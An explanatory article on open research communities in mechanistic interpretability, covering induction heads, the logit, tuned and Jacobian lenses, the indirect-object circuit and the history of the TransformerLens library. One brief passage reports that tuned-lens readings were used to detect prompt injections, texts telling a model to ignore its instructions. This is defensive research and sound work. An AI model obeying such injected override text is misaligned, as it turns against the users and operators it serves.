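# Open communities in mechanistic interpretability: shared tools, problem lists and results

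## What these researchers study and how the community formed

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Training automatically adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers it computes with, using large amounts of data, so the people who build a network can run it without knowing how it arrives at an answer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that progress in the field could give greater assurance about how AI systems will behave.

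Since about 2022, much of this research has come from people outside the large AI laboratories. Volunteers, students and grant-funded researchers work with free software, downloadable models and public lists of open problems, and they discuss results on forums and chat servers that anyone can read.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3 and later language models. A transformer language model predicts what comes next in a piece of text. The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer reads from the vector at each token position and adds its own result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts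 the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next.

An activation is any number or vector that the network computes while processing a text. Activations depend on the text, unlike parameters, which stay the same.

A layer usually has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately, with a large set of neurons, units that each compute a single number. Without attention heads a model could use only the present token to guess the next one: it could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and little more. What one head adds to the residual stream at position *i* is

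Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, and W_V and W_O are parameter matrices. The attention weight Aᵢⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much position *i* takes from position *j*. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this expression has two parts. The weights A determine where the information comes from, and the product W_O W_V determines what the head copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

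### An induction head completing a name

When a text mentions Neel Nanda several times and then breaks off after "Neel", even a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs predicts "Nanda". It does this using two heads in different layers. General statistics of English would not put "Nanda" among the most likely next words. Nanda, a co-author of Elhage and colleagues' paper, uses this example in his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*.

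This example treats each name as one token for simplicity. A "previous token head" in the earlier layer copies some information about each token into the position after it, so the residual stream at "Nanda" contains information about "Neel". At the final "Neel", the induction head in the later layer attends mostly to positions that follow an earlier "Neel", which here means the earlier "Nanda". The head copies "Nanda" forward and raises its logit. Induction heads never appear in one-layer models because the match depends on information from an earlier layer.

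Elhage and colleagues then gave the heads what they considered the hardest test, a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right positions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as any head that shows this copying behaviour on repeated random tokens. The definition suits an open community because anyone who can run a model and record its attention weights can apply it.

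Olsson and colleagues wanted to show that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. Across 34 transformers, they saw this ability develop abruptly early in training, at the same time as the induction heads. They also switched heads off, more than 50,000 times in all, and recorded the effect. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Nanda notes in his talk that researchers use "induction head" both for heads that show the behaviour and for heads that work by the two-step mechanism, and it is not obvious that these are always the same heads. *What Needs to Go Right for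 an Induction Head?* lists other open questions, including why a model forms more than one induction head and how these heads depend on each other.

### Circuits, features and probes

The pair of heads in this example is a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components, with their connections, that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. They have to show that it does, usually by altering parts of the subset and watching the output.

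A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for some property of the input. In the simplest case, the direction is a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves at a particular angle. They gave seven arguments for this reading, including tests with artificial curves and with images rotated until one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle began to. They also built a curve detector by setting its parameters by hand, based on their account of how the original neurons work, and it behaved much like them.

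Other neurons were harder to interpret. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no property that these share. If two such neurons have five meanings each, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, which makes the circuit very hard to understand. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, later became a popular way to address this problem.

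A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property of the input from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Even the first conclusion requires careful experimental design. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that many early probes lacked it and appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. A probing result is therefore more convincing when changing the activations also changes the model's output as predicted.

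### Why small models opened the field

All these methods need access to a model's activations, which a chat service that returns only text does not provide. Researchers can get them from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of the language model that preceded GPT-3, runs on an ordinary computer. A student can record its activations, change one, run the model again and see the result within seconds, without paying to train it. In December 2022 Nanda published a list for newcomers, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. He called it one of the joys of the field that people can get results in small models or in models that others trained.

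Such results would be of limited interest if they held only for small models. The favourite example of a result that also holds for large ones is induction heads, which researchers first found in two-layer models and then, Nanda reports, in models with 13 billion parameters. This is only one case, though, and it may not be typical. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress with them, and they called this a major weakness of their work. According to Nanda, MLPs hold about two thirds of a language model's parameters.

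### Where the community came from

The vocabulary of features and circuits dates from March 2020, when six researchers at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, the first article in a series about circuits in image models, on Distill, an online machine-learning journal. One of them, Chris Olah, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a classifier's decision. Olah and colleagues invited interested readers to join the project on Distill's Slack, a chat workspace. In *Thread*, the series' main page, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) asked readers to report mistakes publicly on the code-hosting site GitHub. Articles were by invitation, so outsiders could join the discussion more easily than they could publish in the series.

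Researchers from this project then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models instead of image models. The company's Transformer Circuits Thread began in December 2021 with a paper by Elhage and colleagues, followed by one from Olsson and colleagues in March 2022. Anyone could read the results, but only Anthropic staff did the research and wrote the papers.

EleutherAI formed in July 2020 to build a public replica of GPT-3, according to Phang, Bradley and colleagues in *EleutherAI* (2022). Most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. The group works on a Discord server that anyone may join, and nearly all its channels are open. Newcomers can read old discussions, including half-supported guesses and failed experiments that rarely get published. Phang and colleagues contrast this with groups that release their models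 and data freely but work in invitation-only or private channels. By 2022 EleutherAI had released language models with up to 20 billion parameters. Its interpretability research was still unpublished in October of that year, so at first it mattered to the field mainly as a meeting place and a source of models.

In 2022, Nanda connected these strands with a software library and a problem list. The library, TransformerLens, made basic operations on a GPT-style model quick to carry out, and the problem list gave beginners ideas for using it. The list also directed them to EleutherAI's server and to a separate Discord for mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023, most of the community's research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Many academics who had studied the insides of language models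 for years did not know the community existed. Partly for this reason, the word "mechanistic" can now describe who wrote a paper as well as the method they used.

### Who takes part

The participants differ mainly in who pays and supervises them. Volunteers are unpaid. Phang and colleagues report anecdotally that people with little computer science background and no research experience led projects within weeks. They also saw enthusiastic members drift away or deliver work late, and they considered keeping people committed a persistent problem.

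Independent researchers work without a post at a laboratory or university, often on a personal grant that pays for their time but doesn't provide a supervisor. Much of the money comes from charities close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good. Saphra and Wiegreffe put the total for mechanistic interpretability at millions of dollars.

Mentored programmes give students a supervisor. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. If Nanda is right that research skill is especially hard to gain without a mentor and that mentors are hard to find, this supervision is very valuable.

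Laboratory staff have salaries, colleagues and access to models that nobody outside can inspect, but they have always had some contact with outside researchers. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) summarises discussions among people at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, as well as some independent researchers.

One person can hold several of these positions, either at the same time or one after another. Nanda worked on induction heads at Anthropic before he wrote his list for beginners, and EleutherAI's account of itself lists a university as the second affiliation of several of its authors. Calling a result "community work" therefore doesn't specify who did it, who funded it or who advised on it.

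### Four questions about open research

Newcomers have no professor or manager to assign topics, so it is not obvious how they choose their problems. A public list helps, but Nanda says he selected problems on which beginners could most easily make progress, and these may not be the most important ones.

It is equally unclear how results posted on a forum without referees are checked. Phang and colleagues trust the open-source principle that enough readers will find any error, but this works only if some of those readers rerun the experiments.

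Tools may also affect researchers' results and which experiments they choose. Elhage and colleagues added a correction to one diagram in their paper because a bug in their own software library had distorted it. A bug in a library that hundreds of people share could spread errors much further. Even a library without bugs makes some experiments easier than others, and people with little time will tend to do the easy ones.

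In July 2024, when his list was about a year and a half old, Nanda added a note saying he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems because it did not mention sparse autoencoders.

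## The logit lens, a blog post that became a standard method

The logit lens is a technique for finding which token a language model would predict if its computation stopped at a given layer. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it on the forum LessWrong in *interpreting GPT* (2020). According to the post, most earlier work on the insides of transformers had focused on attention more than on what a model has worked out by each layer. The method became standard. The Bau Lab, a university research group, starts its teaching chapter on such techniques with the post, which it calls "an anonymous blog post", and forum authors were still linking to it in July 2026.

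### A prediction at every layer

The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers at each token position and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream, which puts its numbers on a standard scale. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token, to get the logits. nostalgebraist applied these two operations to the residual stream at earlier layers:

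logits_ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The logit lens leaves out whatever the later layers would add to it.

Suppose a model has three layers, a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words, and has to continue "The capital of France is". The rows of W_U are (4, 0) for "the", (3, 3) for "Rome" and (0, 4) for "Paris". To keep the arithmetic short, normalisation here only scales each vector to length 1.

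| After layer | h | norm(h) | Logit of "the" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Most likely word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | 3 | 0 | "the" (72%) |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.2 | 4.2 | 2.4 | "Rome" (65%) |
| 3 | (0, 6) | (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 4 | "Paris" (72%) |

The first prediction is merely a common word, the second is a capital city but the wrong one, and the third is correct.

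GPT-2 behaved similarly. Its early layers gave either nonsense or words of the right part of speech, and its middle layers often came close to the final prediction. One test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" at intermediate layers, although the model's final choice was a comma and the abstract continues with "billion". In another text, the model had to repeat "plasma" from earlier in the passage, and "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

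The design of a transformer doesn't guarantee that this will work. A model could rotate its residual stream at every layer without losing any information, and W_U would then give meaningless results until the final layer. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and training penalises large parameters, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. nostalgebraist also warned that activations probably contain information that no list of likely tokens can show.

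### Where the readings go wrong

In May 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models, including GPT-Neo, an early family of open-weight models from EleutherAI. The lens gave almost nothing useful for GPT-Neo's intermediate layers. It helped somewhat to keep the model's last layer and skip only the layers before it. Even so, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

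One possible cause came up in the comments on the forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*. A commenter measured GPT-Neo's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Their average length was 11.4, and their mean vector had length 11, so almost all of each embedding was an offset common to every token. If an offset like this stays in the residual stream until the late layers, the logit lens decodes it as if it were information about the text.

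Belrose and colleagues also found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also favoured some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, they averaged each token's probability over many texts, once for the lens and once for the model's final output, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages, which measures how much they differ. For most layers of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. Because of this bias, a change in the reading from one layer to the next may come from the lens rather than the model's computation.

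### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues, who came from EleutherAI, the research organisation FAR AI and three universities, repaired the method by adding a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

logits_ℓ = W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix A_ℓ converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the final layer, because the two differ more the further apart the layers are.

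Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ. It starts from the ordinary logit lens, with A_ℓ as the identity matrix and b_ℓ as zero, and runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each to bring the lens's distribution close to the model's final one. Because the target is the model's output rather than the next word in the text, training doesn't reward the lens for learning anything about language that the model hasn't learned. Training a full set took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

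The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens, and with much less bias, in every model family tested: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM, OPT and Pythia. It also needed little retraining. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it. The KL divergence from the model's output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

A lens could predict the output well and still rely on different information than the model does, which is the usual weakness of probes. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed them from the model's activations. At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction affected the lens strongly but the model only weakly.

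Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens's predictions across layers to detect prompt injections, which are texts that tell a model to ignore its instructions. This method detected them perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, but a simpler method that used the activations of one middle layer did just as well on those five. The tuned lens beat the simpler method on only one task.

### The Jacobian lens

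In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published another version, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call it "a principled refinement of the logit lens" and credit the tuned lens with the idea of one linear map per layer.

They obtain the map from derivatives:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

logits_ℓ = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

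The derivative is a matrix called a Jacobian. Each entry measures how much one number in the final residual stream at position t′ changes per small change in one number at layer ℓ and position t. E is an average over all positions t, all t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a reading lists words the model is disposed to produce at some point, not just next.

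In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. At a token in the middle of the copied sentence, the readings went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven", although none of these words appeared in the output. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readings just before the answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction in the activations for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

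They compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the next token. The Jacobian lens found this concept most reliably in all six, and the tuned lens did worst. On a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens already gave "red" 38% of the way through the model. The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst.

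In the early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from b_ℓ, which is the same for every text. A good match with the final output can therefore be a poor guide to what a layer is computing. However, the inventors of the Jacobian lens ran this comparison themselves, on prompts they chose and on Anthropic's own models. They also report that the logit lens remains very useful in practice and finds much of the same content in later layers.

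Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues' larger claim is that the Jacobian lens picks out a small set of representations with a similar function, which a model can report on and reason with. To test this, they split the representation of a concept into a part built from at most 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's lens part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. This is good evidence that the lens part matters for what the model reports. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experiences.

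The lens can detect only concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models have a comparable workspace.

### Corrections and tests by outsiders

Readers soon improved nostalgebraist's post, which had appeared without peer review. nostalgebraist originally claimed that GPT-2 discards the input token almost at once, because after one layer the activations already looked more like the output than the input. A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that KL divergence is not a true distance, so the plots could not show how far the activations had moved. Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input instead. nostalgebraist added these plots and credited both readers. The jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller,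 and input tokens often stayed among the top few thousand of the 50,257 candidates.

The post came with a notebook that anyone could run in a browser. The 2021 notebook for GPT-Neo could be run the same way, so the fault was public almost two years before the tuned lens fixed it. In the meantime, several groups used the logit lens in their own research. The fix also took more than a blogger's spare time. Belrose and colleagues thank a cloud company for computing resources, a member of the OPT team for help with training, and nostalgebraist for discussions. They released their code and the trained lenses, and the Tuned Lens documentation includes a tutorial on using them with TransformerLens.

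Anthropic published the 2026 paper on its own Transformer Circuits Thread. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace model behind much of the work. Outsiders cannot rerun the main experiments because the Claude models are closed, but Gurnee and colleagues released their code, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open-weight models.

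Others took up the method within months. *J-Space*, an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the averaged Jacobian to the best possible linear readout and proposes an improved lens. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that the method favours what they call coherent features, roughly the directions along which small changes grow strongly and consistently through the network. They say this explains the earlier results, but take no position on the global workspace.

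*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result from a self-described beginner who used an Intel Mac and code written with the help of AI. The first test measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. This isn't surprising, since Gurnee and colleagues had reported that their lens is worst at this task. The Jacobian lens also did worse in a second test, which was fairer because it used tokens up to five positions ahead. Neither test looked for unspoken intermediate steps, so the main claim stands, but the post gives no evidence that the Jacobian lens helps on the small models that most volunteers can run.

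The beginner also noticed that one good result was misleading. With all but the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ set to zero, the Jacobian lens scored best at 7 of 11 layers, but it had only nine different top predictions across 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces. These tokens are so common that a lens can score well by predicting them whatever the text.

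## TransformerLens, a shared library for experiments on model internals

TransformerLens is a free Python library for recording and changing a language model's activations. Neel Nanda started it in 2022, after he left Anthropic to do independent research. He writes on the project page that he was frustrated because the public software of the time was excellent for using and training models but offered very little for studying their internals.

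The logit lens needs only the residual stream after each layer, which Hugging Face's standard software returns on request. Many other experiments read the vectors inside a single attention head, or change one value partway through a run and let the model continue from there. TransformerLens made both possible in a few lines of code.

### Hooks and caches

A hook is a function that runs when a model's computation reaches a certain point. TransformerLens names each point where a hook can be attached. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 12 layers, numbered from 0, with 12 attention heads each. `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` refers to the residual stream entering the first layer, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` refers to that layer's attention weights.

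Most experiments use two commands. The first, `run_with_cache`, runs the model on a text and stores its activations by name. For a text of ten tokens and a layer with 12 heads, the entry for the attention weights contains 12 × 10 × 10 numbers, one for each head and pair of positions. The repeated-token test for induction heads needs only these weights.

The second command, `run_with_hooks`, lets the researcher attach functions to chosen points in the model. Each function receives the activation at its point and can return a replacement, which the rest of the model uses. A function can set a head's output to zero, add a vector to the residual stream or insert a value from another run.

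### Patching an activation

Activation patching tests whether an activation causes a behaviour by replacing it with the corresponding activation from another run. For example, GPT-2 Small continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right continuation is "John". The two sentences have the same number of tokens, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.

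Researchers usually measure the result by the logit difference:

LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive value means the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". A value of 3 means "Mary" is about 20 times as likely. Unlike the probability of "Mary" alone, the logit difference doesn't change when a patch makes both names more likely by the same factor.

The experiment has three steps. The researcher first runs the model on the original sentence, the clean run, and caches its activations. The next step is to run the model on the altered sentence, the corrupted run, and record its logit difference. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run with one activation replaced by its clean counterpart. The recovery score shows how far this moved the answer back towards "Mary":

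recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 12 | 15 | −3 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with clean output of head A | 14 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Corrupted, with clean output of head B | 12 | 15 | −3 | 0 |
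| Corrupted, with clean output of head C | 11.5 | 15.5 | −4 | −0.17 |

Head A carries information that matters for the choice of name, and head B does not. Head C has a negative score because it makes the correct answer less likely. The scores of different heads need not add up to 1, so head A's score of 0.75 doesn't mean that it accounts for three quarters of the effect.

Some results are known in advance and can be used to check the code. The two sentences differ only at the second mention of a name, so patching the residual stream there, before the first layer, turns the corrupted run into the clean one, and recovery is exactly 1. At earlier positions recovery is exactly 0, because activations depend only on the current and preceding tokens and are therefore the same in both runs. Recovery is 1 again at the final position after the last layer, since the model computes its prediction from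 that vector. Attention heads must carry the information from the name to the end of the sentence somewhere between those two points, and repeating the experiment for each layer and position shows where.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small completes such sentences. They called the task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". All five researchers worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and one was also at the University of California, Berkeley.

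Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small preferred the correct name to the other one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the model on the same task. The two figures probably measure different things. The correct name had an average probability of only 49% in the earlier data, so a word that is not a name can sometimes be the model's top prediction.

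Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which changes what one head sends to chosen later components but leaves its other effects unchanged. They also patched in the opposite direction from the example above, putting activations from sentences with three unrelated names into runs on normal sentences and looking for a fall in the logit difference.

Three heads in layers 9 and 10 write the answer directly. These "name mover heads" attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. In a separate test of copying, the name given to one of these heads was among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

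The name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John" because four heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce their attention to "John". These four heads get their information from earlier heads, which are active at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. Two of the earlier heads are induction heads, although here their output marks a position instead of predicting the next word. The name movers mainly receive information about the position of the first "John", and to a lesser extent about the name itself. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

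The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. One class makes the correct answer less likely, perhaps because lower confidence reduces the training loss when the model is wrong.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it, except the MLPs, with average activations. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference, which they call faithfulness. A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still be missing parts. When they switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that did not normally move the name moved it instead. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

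Wang and colleagues then devised a stricter test. If the circuit is complete, removing any group of heads should affect the circuit and the whole model equally. This held for random groups and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst groups, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and those that push against the answer, was about as faithful as the full circuit and did about as badly in this search. The 26 heads are therefore a well-supported account of the main mechanism, but not a complete one. Wang and colleagues report these failures themselves and left the MLPs to future work.

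The circuit also led to the prediction that a second "Mary" should cause more errors if the model relies on detecting which name occurs twice. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%, while adding one about John instead lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

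This became one of the field's standard exercises. ARENA, a set of free tutorials by Callum McDougall, includes a replication written with TransformerLens. The circuit is now too well known to be a fair test of AI agents meant to discover circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 described the main classes of heads, cited TransformerLens tutorials and wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

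### Weight processing

Until version 3, TransformerLens changed a model's parameters when loading it. These changes make some analyses easier and preserve the model's predictions, but they alter many of its internal values. *Further comments*, a page of technical notes on the library, derives each change.

The main one concerns LayerNorm, the normalisation that GPT-2 applies whenever a layer reads from the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their typical size, which gives a standardised vector x̂. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. With w and b for these learned numbers, and W and c for the parameters of the layer that follows, the result is

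W(w ⊙ x̂ + b) + c = W′x̂ + c′

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, W′ = W · diag(w) and c′ = Wb + c. The library stores W′ and c′ in place of the originals and drops w and b. This is called folding LayerNorm into the next layer.

The library also centres the parameters that write to the residual stream, so that each vector they add has a mean of zero. This doesn't change what later layers receive, because LayerNorm would subtract the mean anyway.

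For example, suppose the residual stream is (5, 3), w is (2, 0.5), b is (0, 1), W is (3, 4) and c is 0. The mean is 4, so x̂ is (1, −1). Folding changes W to W′ = (6, 2) and c to c′ = 4.

| Value | Original model | Processed model |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (5, 3) | (1, −1) |
| Output of LayerNorm | (2, 0.5) | (1, −1) |
| Output of the next layer | 8 | 8 |

The library also centres the unembedding matrix, which gives the logits a mean of zero. This doesn't affect the probabilities, because it subtracts the same number from every logit. Each attention head also adds a vector that doesn't depend on the text, because its attention weights always sum to 1. The library moves these vectors from the heads to the layer as a whole.

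Probabilities and logit differences therefore stay the same, but the logits change. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns users not to expect logits to match Hugging Face's after processing. A researcher who compares the length of residual stream vectors in two papers, or applies a probe trained on the original activations to the processed ones, may also get different numbers even though both models give identical predictions.

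The two versions can give different predictions after an intervention. Setting a head's output to zero removes its constant in the original model but not in the processed one, where the library has moved the constant elsewhere. Patching from another run avoids this problem if both runs use the same version, because the constant is then present in both. Replacing an activation with its average also avoids it. Wang and colleagues chose averages over zeros because later parts of a model may depend on a head's average output, and because setting outputs to zero had given them noisy results.

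Version 3 reversed the default and loads the original parameters, which the TransformerLens migration guide describes as the biggest change in behaviour. Users who need the old values have to request them with an extra command. Direct logit attribution, for example, depends on the old values. It multiplies each component's output by the unembedding matrix to estimate that component's contribution to the logits. Old code that switches to the new loading command but omits the extra one may still run but produce different numbers.

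### From EasyTransformer to version 2

Nanda modelled the library's core features on Garcon, an internal tool built by Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah that gave Anthropic's staff convenient access to their models' activations. TransformerLens gave people outside the company similar access to the activations of models they could download. Nanda credits Elhage and Olah with showing how much good infrastructure helps exploratory research.

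The library was first called EasyTransformer, and Wang and colleagues released their code in a repository with that name. The library's interface changed after it was renamed TransformerLens, and the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* included instructions for people with older code to install the previous version.

Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, took over maintenance from Nanda. In April 2024, Bloom passed it on to Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years of experience and no research background. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes his first month, when he worked part-time. He and other contributors cleared the backlog of proposed code changes, many of which had long awaited a reply, and merged about 30 from around 20 people.

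Meyer wanted to make the library approachable for as many people as possible without limiting experts, and to make the code easier to maintain as new models kept appearing. One file had grown to nearly 3,000 lines, with 18 classes in no clear order. He split it up without changing how anyone used the code.

The release was called 2.0 mainly to mark a promise, made by Meyer, that from then on only a new major version would break existing code. Earlier updates had renamed or removed things that users' code relied on, so a project written for version 1.0 might not run on version 1.17. Meyer found several such changes while updating old demonstrations and decided that tracking down the rest would not be worth the time. Compatibility matters for replication because a published notebook is of little use if it stops running a year later. For anything written before 2.0, it is safest to install the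 version it was written with.

Version 2.0 also dropped a recently added feature for working with sparse autoencoders. Bloom's separate library, SAELens, took it over.

### Errors in shared code

Adding models was the hardest part of working on TransformerLens, because the library had its own implementation of a transformer and contributors had to fit every new kind of model into it. This let an experiment written once run on any supported model. But each addition could introduce a small difference from the original model, and an experiment on an inaccurate copy can produce a result that isn't true of the original.

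Meyer said one of the two main problems with new models was getting their logits to match those of Hugging Face's version, and he planned a tool to compare them automatically. At the time, the tests ran real models only for the smaller sizes in each family. This left out families such as LLaMA, whose smallest model had about 7 billion parameters. GPT-2 Small was therefore easier to check than most of the larger models people later studied.

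Users have found mismatches. An issue list on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, includes a report that logit attribution gave different values for Google's Gemma 2. On GitHub, a user showed two Qwen1.5 chat models answering "Hello!" with strings of repeated Chinese characters. The user was running a test version of macOS, so the library may not have been at fault. Nobody would publish a finding about a model that produced such output, so researchers should worry more about small errors that leave the text fluent.

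Another problem came up in the comments on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, a forum post about a version of GPT-2 without LayerNorm. TransformerLens loaded every GPT-2 as if it used LayerNorm with the standard settings, which overwrote a constant that the modification depended on. A commenter noticed this and posted code to correct it manually. Anyone who loaded the model without that fix would have studied a different model from the one the post described.

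It is unclear whether errors like these have changed any published result. Finding out would require rerunning old experiments on the original implementations, which few people have a reason to do.

Version 3, released on 17 April 2026, removes much of the risk by no longer reimplementing models. Its new system, TransformerBridge, keeps Hugging Face's own implementation and adds hooks through an adapter, code that matches the parts of one architecture to the library's standard names (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). Meyer had listed a general wrapper of this kind among several ideas in his announcement of version 2.0, but he thought it very likely that none of them would be the solution.

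The library supported roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. Version 3 started with 48 architectures and 9,000 models, and by June 2026 the project page listed more than 50 architectures and more than 9,000 models. Not all of these models have passed a test. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* lists a status and verification date for each one, and the text quality checks cover only English.

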